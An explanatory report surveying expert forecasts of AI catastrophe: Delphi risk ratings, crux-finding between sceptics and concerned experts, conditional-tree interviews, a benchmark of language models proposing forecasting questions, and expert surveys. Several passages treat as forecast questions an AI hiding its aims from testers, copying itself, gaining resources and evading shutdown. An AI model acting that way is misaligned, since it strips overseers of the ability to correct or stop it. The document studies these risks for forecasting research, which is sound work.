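The panel seemed to have supplied the missing weights in November 2025, when the institute reported that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance, which would leave 49% for moderate progress. With the same conditional estimates as before, the overall probability of catastrophe would be 5.3%.

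However, the question asked experts what percentage of panel members would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality, not how likely each scenario was. A reader objected that this percentage is a share of votes. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote might give that candidate a 90% chance of winning, and nobody could work out the 90% from the 55%.

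Two imaginary panel members show how far apart the numbers can be:

- Farah is certain that progress by 2030 will be moderate, but expects 30% of the panel to call it rapid. She answers 30% for rapid progress, although she gives it no chance.
- Goran thinks there is a 60% chance of progress so rapid that everyone will agree about it, and a 40% chance of progress so slow that everyone will agree about that. If he reports the share he thinks most likely, he answers 100% for rapid progress. If he averages over the two possibilities, he answers 60%.

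The answer equals the person's probability only in the last case. For that to happen, the instructions would have had to tell people to average, and everyone would have to expect the panel to agree in 2030.

A coauthor of the report defended the question, arguing that no measurement can determine in 2030 which scenario best describes the world, so the panel's later opinion gives the institute something to score. That is a good reason to ask about votes, and it is the idea behind reciprocal scoring, but it doesn't make the answers probabilities. The institute had corrected the report by early December 2025, after the blogger titotal also raised the problem. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

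The reader also complained that the slow scenario already involves a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. A person who expected less still had to choose one of the three scenarios. The author replied that "best matching" allows for progress slower than the slow scenario or faster than the rapid one. The author added that some panel members thought the slow scenario had already come true.

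If experts can't agree on whether a description fits the present, they may imagine quite different worlds when asked to assume it. Some of the differences in their conditional estimates would then come from the wording. Even if the 2025 figures had been probabilities, they would be poor weights for estimates made in 2026, after another half-year of fast progress in AI.

### Twenty-four risks rated one by one

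*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 Delphi study, divides AI risk by type. Each of the 272 experts rated the risks they knew about by distributing 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for 2025 to 2030. They rated each risk twice, once assuming that companies and governments would continue their existing practices and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

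| Risk | Catastrophic harm, existing practices | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The organisers kept the description of the efforts short because they worried that details, such as a level of spending, would anchor the experts' answers. The averages in the table may therefore combine answers from one expert who imagined voluntary testing and another who imagined a strict licensing law. Policymakers can't tell from the table which measures would reduce the risk, whereas the epidemic study named the safeguards.

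The format may also have affected the numbers. Fox and Clemen describe a tendency to divide probability equally among the options, which would move estimates towards 20% when there are five levels of harm. The two highest averages are close to that. Some risks scored much lower, so the experts weren't just dividing the points equally, but the tendency would still raise the estimate for any risk whose true chance of catastrophe is well below 20%.

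The severity levels were hard to compare. A worldwide collapse of democracy counted as "catastrophic", as did a million deaths. A $50 billion loss fitted no level, because "severe" stopped at $10 billion and "catastrophic" started at $100 billion.

Experts could read each other's reasons and revise their answers twice, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. Their typical expectations of harm were similar, but they still differed sharply on how many points to give to catastrophe, especially for risks without historical precedents, such as misaligned AI.

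The organisers didn't ask how likely it was that at least one of the 24 catastrophes would happen, and the separate answers don't determine that probability. If all 24 shared one underlying cause, and the less likely ones happened only when the most likely one did, the overall probability would be 21.5%. If the risks were independent, it would be at least 89%, because 18 of them had a chance of 10% or more and the other six had at least 5%. The categories also overlap. A terrorist attack with a virus designed by AI could count as a dangerous capability or as a use of weapons, so adding the probabilities of those two categories would count it twice.

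The organisers also asked every expert, whatever their speciality, to choose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, and concentration of power came second. Both also ranked near the top by severity. But overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' worries and only 20th by severity. The experts may have cared about harms that the five levels captured poorly, or they may have judged risks outside their own field by how often they had heard about them.

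## Studies of which claims divide the experts

To find out what would change an expert's mind, and not just what worries the expert, researchers look for cruxes. A crux is a claim that would substantially change a person's overall estimate if the person learned whether it was true. If a claim is a crux for people on both sides of a dispute, evidence about it might bring them closer together.

### How to measure a crux

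Suppose an expert sees a 30% chance that testers will catch an AI system hiding its aims by 2030. If they do, the expert will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, and if they don't, at 5%. The expert's current estimate should then be 9.5%:

30% × 20% + 70% × 5% = 9.5%

Learning the answer would either raise this estimate by 10.5 percentage points or lower it by 4.5. The expected size of the change is 6.3 points:

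30% × 10.5 + 70% × 4.5 = 6.3

The expected rise and the expected fall are each 3.15, half of the sum, so they cancel out. They must cancel, because an expert who expected to become more worried on average should already be more worried.

A good crux needs a large effect and a reasonable chance of going either way. If the expert gave the discovery only a 1% chance, the expected change would be 0.3 points. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call such unlikely but alarming events "red flags" in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

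They don't measure the change in percentage points, because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Their measure, called value of information, uses entropy, which is 1 bit for a probability of 50% and zero for 0% or 100%:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The value of information is the entropy of the current estimate minus the average entropy after learning the answer. For the expert in the example, entropy would fall from 0.453 bits to an average of 0.417, removing about 8% of the uncertainty. Knowing whether the catastrophe happens would remove all of it. On this measure 8% is a lot, because the answer would either double the expert's estimate or nearly halve it.

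Resolving one person's crux won't necessarily reduce a disagreement between two people. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculate how far apart two people expect to be once they know the answer. In their example, Alice gives extinction a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, so by 2030 they should agree almost completely.

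### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for cruxes, the questions that underlie experts' disagreement about AI risk, through an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 sceptics from the 2022 tournament, nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The "concerned" group had 11 members, who were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where they summarised each other's views and suggested cruxes.

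Catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people survive but hold no power wouldn't count.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes existential catastrophe by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
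| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups' estimates of existential catastrophe barely converged. At the end, the most worried sceptic, at 2%, was still below the least worried member of the concerned group, at 2.4%. The sceptics' arguments also don't explain all of the movement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them gave the public and political response to AI risk as their reason, at a time when GPT-4 had just come out and governments were starting to react.

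Some sceptics had stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone. When the question allowed for up to 40% of humanity to survive, the ratio between the groups' medians fell from 167 to 32, so the difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only part of the disagreement. The gap between the medians also grew, from 20 to 31 percentage points.

According to Rosenberg and colleagues, misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's best arguments. However, the sceptics' version of the concerned group's case left out an important argument from that group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed the omission, and Soares had made the same argument against Carlsmith. The sceptics' own list included the opposite argument, that extinction requires many things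 to go wrong. The two groups may therefore have understood each other's individual claims better than they understood how the other side combined them.

### The strongest cruxes

The institute collected forecasts on more than 30 possible cruxes, nearly all of which will have an answer by 2030. The table shows some of the strongest, again with median answers. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they don't always average out to the group's overall estimate.

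| Group | Question | Chance of "yes" | Estimate if yes | Estimate if no | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | Do three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates? | 20% | 6% | 32% | 2.4% |
| Concerned | Do two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year? | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2.0% |
| Concerned | Do testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown? | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1.4% |
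| Sceptics | Does the median superforecaster put AI extinction at 5% or more? | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| Sceptics | Are superforecasters over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100? | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.5% |
| Sceptics | Do testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown? | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Each group's best crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This is understandable, since trusted colleagues would presumably have a reason, but it doesn't show what evidence would persuade them. Among the other strong cruxes, the concerned group cared most about progress in alignment, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power. Research that settled one group's doubts might therefore not change the other group's views.

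Several questions that often come up in public debate had no value for the median member of either group. They included whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year, whether the government would require AI systems to be tested before deployment, and whether AI would become a partisan issue.

The question about copying and shutdown would narrow the expected gap between the two sides the most. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, it would reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

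This may reflect arithmetic as much as AI. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will ever raise that estimate above 1%, so a single question is unlikely to change a sceptic's estimate much. Participants also judged the questions one at a time, and several surprising answers together might have a much larger effect. Better questions may also exist, and other things can happen in the 70 years between 2030 and 2100.

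The two groups may have understood the same question differently. When asked to imagine an AI system evading shutdown, a concerned participant might picture it resisting a powerful government, while a sceptic might picture a harmless case that only technically met the criteria.

### Agreement over a thousand years

Both the sceptics and the concerned group expected very capable AI this century. They also gave similar probabilities to at least one severe outcome within 1,000 years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low well-being caused by AI. The sceptics spread this risk over the centuries, while the concerned group put most of it before 2100.

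This suggests that the groups disagree partly about how quickly capable AI would become dangerous. But the long-range question both extended the deadline and added outcomes much milder than extinction, so it can't show how much of the narrowing came from each change. Forecasts for the year 3000 are also even harder to take literally than forecasts for 2100.

Rosenberg and colleagues name four main long-term disagreements: how soon AI will far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for them to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Most of these correspond to one of Carlsmith's premises. The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world would change slowly, as it usually has, while the concerned group started from the example of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

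The concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter thought their position required such arguments, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it would happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. A sceptic who takes this view may not be able to name a false premise. Claim-by-claim questions could then produce a probability for every premise without revealing the sceptic's main objection, which is to relying on long arguments about the future.

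The collaboration can't show how common any of these views are. The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, and there were only 22 of them.

### Interviews that produce questions

Between 2022 and 2023, the institute also tested a way to find cruxes through interviews. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe one-hour interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. The method works like this:

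1. The interviewee estimates the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100.
2. The interviewee names events that could plausibly happen by some earlier date, such as 2030, and would change that estimate.
3. After choosing one of these events, the interviewee gives a new estimate on the assumption that it has happened.
4. The interviewee repeats this for later dates, assuming that the earlier events have happened too.
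5. Staff turn the events into precise questions, and forecasters rate how much each answer would tell them.

The result is a chain of conditional probabilities, like Carlsmith's. His premises are required steps towards catastrophe, whereas the events in a conditional tree only have to make it more or less likely. Catastrophe can still happen if one of these events doesn't, so the interviewee never has to multiply the probabilities of a long list of requirements.

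Eight forecasters compared 13 of the 75 questions the interviews produced with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored as more informative than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in forty if the two kinds were equally good. The best interview question, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and society failing to respond effectively, removed 6.3% of the forecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

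The popular questions were easy to beat, because people on forecasting sites choose questions that interest them, and few of those are meant as warning signs of extinction. The eight raters were also fairly sceptical forecasters, and they made some of their judgements in a minute or less. Experts seemed to care more about alignment than the raters did, so another panel might have ranked the questions differently. Above all, the scores measure how much people think they would change their minds, and nobody will know whether they are right until the events happen or do not.

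### Can AI systems find cruxes?

Interviewing 24 people and writing 75 questions took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could do some of it. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) tested how well models propose informative questions in *CruxBench*. They gave eight models recent news about 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each Polymarket question, a model had to propose a related yes-or-no question that would be resolved within a particular 30-day period. Another model then found out when the answer to the proposed question became known, and the researchers compared the original question's average market price in the 24 hours before that time with its average in the 24 hours after.

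| Source of the question | Average score | Equivalent change in a price of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 bits | To 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 bits | To 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 bits | To 57% |
| A random moment | 0.007 bits | To 55% |
| The best moment, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 bits | To 71% |

Only these three models did significantly better than choosing a moment at random. The best moment isn't a realistic target, since nobody could have predicted every jump in the price. All eight models are older than the strongest ones available in late 2026. More capable models tended to score higher, so newer ones may well do better, but they are hard to test with this design because they may have learned about the events in training.

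The score depends heavily on timing. For a market on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year, two models produced nearly the same crux. Claude Opus 4.6's was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. Police arrested two people and charged them four days later. Claude's question scored 0.135 bits and DeepSeek's only 0.002, because the market price had already moved by the time of the charges.

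There is better evidence that the questions were useful. When Dai and colleagues gave other models the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's questions, those models' Brier score on the original market questions improved from 0.198 to 0.176. It's less clear that the method would work for AI catastrophe, because a market price reflects what traders believe about an event they can be paid for, and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

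### Do sceptics know the arguments?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts whether they agreed with nine claims. Most were academics, and about a tenth were AI safety researchers.

| Claim | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
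| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about | 42% |
| People can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% |

At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. Broad agreement that researchers should be concerned is therefore weak evidence of how likely people think a catastrophe is.

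Field found two clusters of opinion. People in one tended to see AI as a tool that users can control, and people in the other as an agent that users may not be able to control. Many respondents didn't know the ideas behind the second view. According to Field's abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea about power-seeking for which Thorstad wanted a better case. In the detailed results, however, 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

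People who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. Worry could instead lead people to read more about AI safety. Or the correlation could come largely from the safety researchers, who need the vocabulary for their work and may have chosen that work because they were already worried.

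Field's one randomised test gives little support to the idea that reading would change minds. Participants read one of four short texts, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. None had a clear effect on their opinions. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so the test could easily have missed a small effect, and people learn much less from a short text than from studying a field. But the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration read much more, and their median estimate moved by just 0.02 percentage points. Only about one in ten invited experts took part in Field's survey, so its percentages may not represent the profession.

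### Disagreements on a podcast

For *Why They Disagree* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to extract arguments from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast instead of questioning people. The models listed the premises behind each conclusion, including those the speaker had left unstated, and sorted them into five types: present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. The researchers then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments and looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

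| Type of premise | Share of premises about existential risk | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

LeCun and Yampolskiy agree that extinction would be unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks that many well-behaved AI systems could restrain a dangerous one. Yampolskiy expects systems to modify themselves, and argues that humanity gets no second chance after an existential disaster. An interviewer could turn each of these points into a premise and ask both men how likely it is to be true.

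The table counts disagreements without measuring their importance. A disagreement that would move a speaker's estimate from 1% to 50% counts the same as one that would move it from 1% to 2%. Podcast guests also choose arguments that will persuade listeners, which may not be the ones that persuaded them. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. The models therefore seem to have reported the arguments accurately, but this doesn't show that they classified the disagreements correctly.

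Koçak and colleagues point out that the adversarial collaboration also found disagreements about causes and forecasts rather than morals. This supports their finding less than it seems to, because the institute had asked for the probability of a precisely defined event, which left little room for moral disagreement. Values matter more when the question is whether a future run by AI would be bad, as the superforecasters' divided answers to Carlsmith's last premise showed.

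### Has locating a disagreement reduced it?

Finding the source of a disagreement about AI risk has never clearly been enough to reduce it. The tournament and the adversarial collaboration both gave people months to exchange arguments, and neither brought the two sides much closer.

Results from other fields are a little more encouraging. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars looked back on projects they had carried out with their opponents. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. These figures are self-reported, and a shift could be small. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but some said their joint studies showed when each side's ideas held.

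Those scholars could run a study and look at the result. The nearest equivalent in AI risk is the laboratory trial of language models. Forecasters' estimates of an outbreak moved closer together after it, though perhaps not because of its results. Researchers can't test extinction directly, but they can test some of the claims behind predictions of it, such as the claim that AI systems try to evade shutdown.

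People may also agree on what to do even if they disagree about the probability. Several sceptics in the collaboration considered their own estimates worryingly high. One argued that the same policies were warranted whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%.

A better test will be possible in a few years, because the participants recorded in 2023 what they would believe if testers found that AI could copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown. If testers find this by the end of 2030, the median sceptic's estimate should rise from 0.1% to 1%. The institute can then ask the sceptics again and check whether it has.
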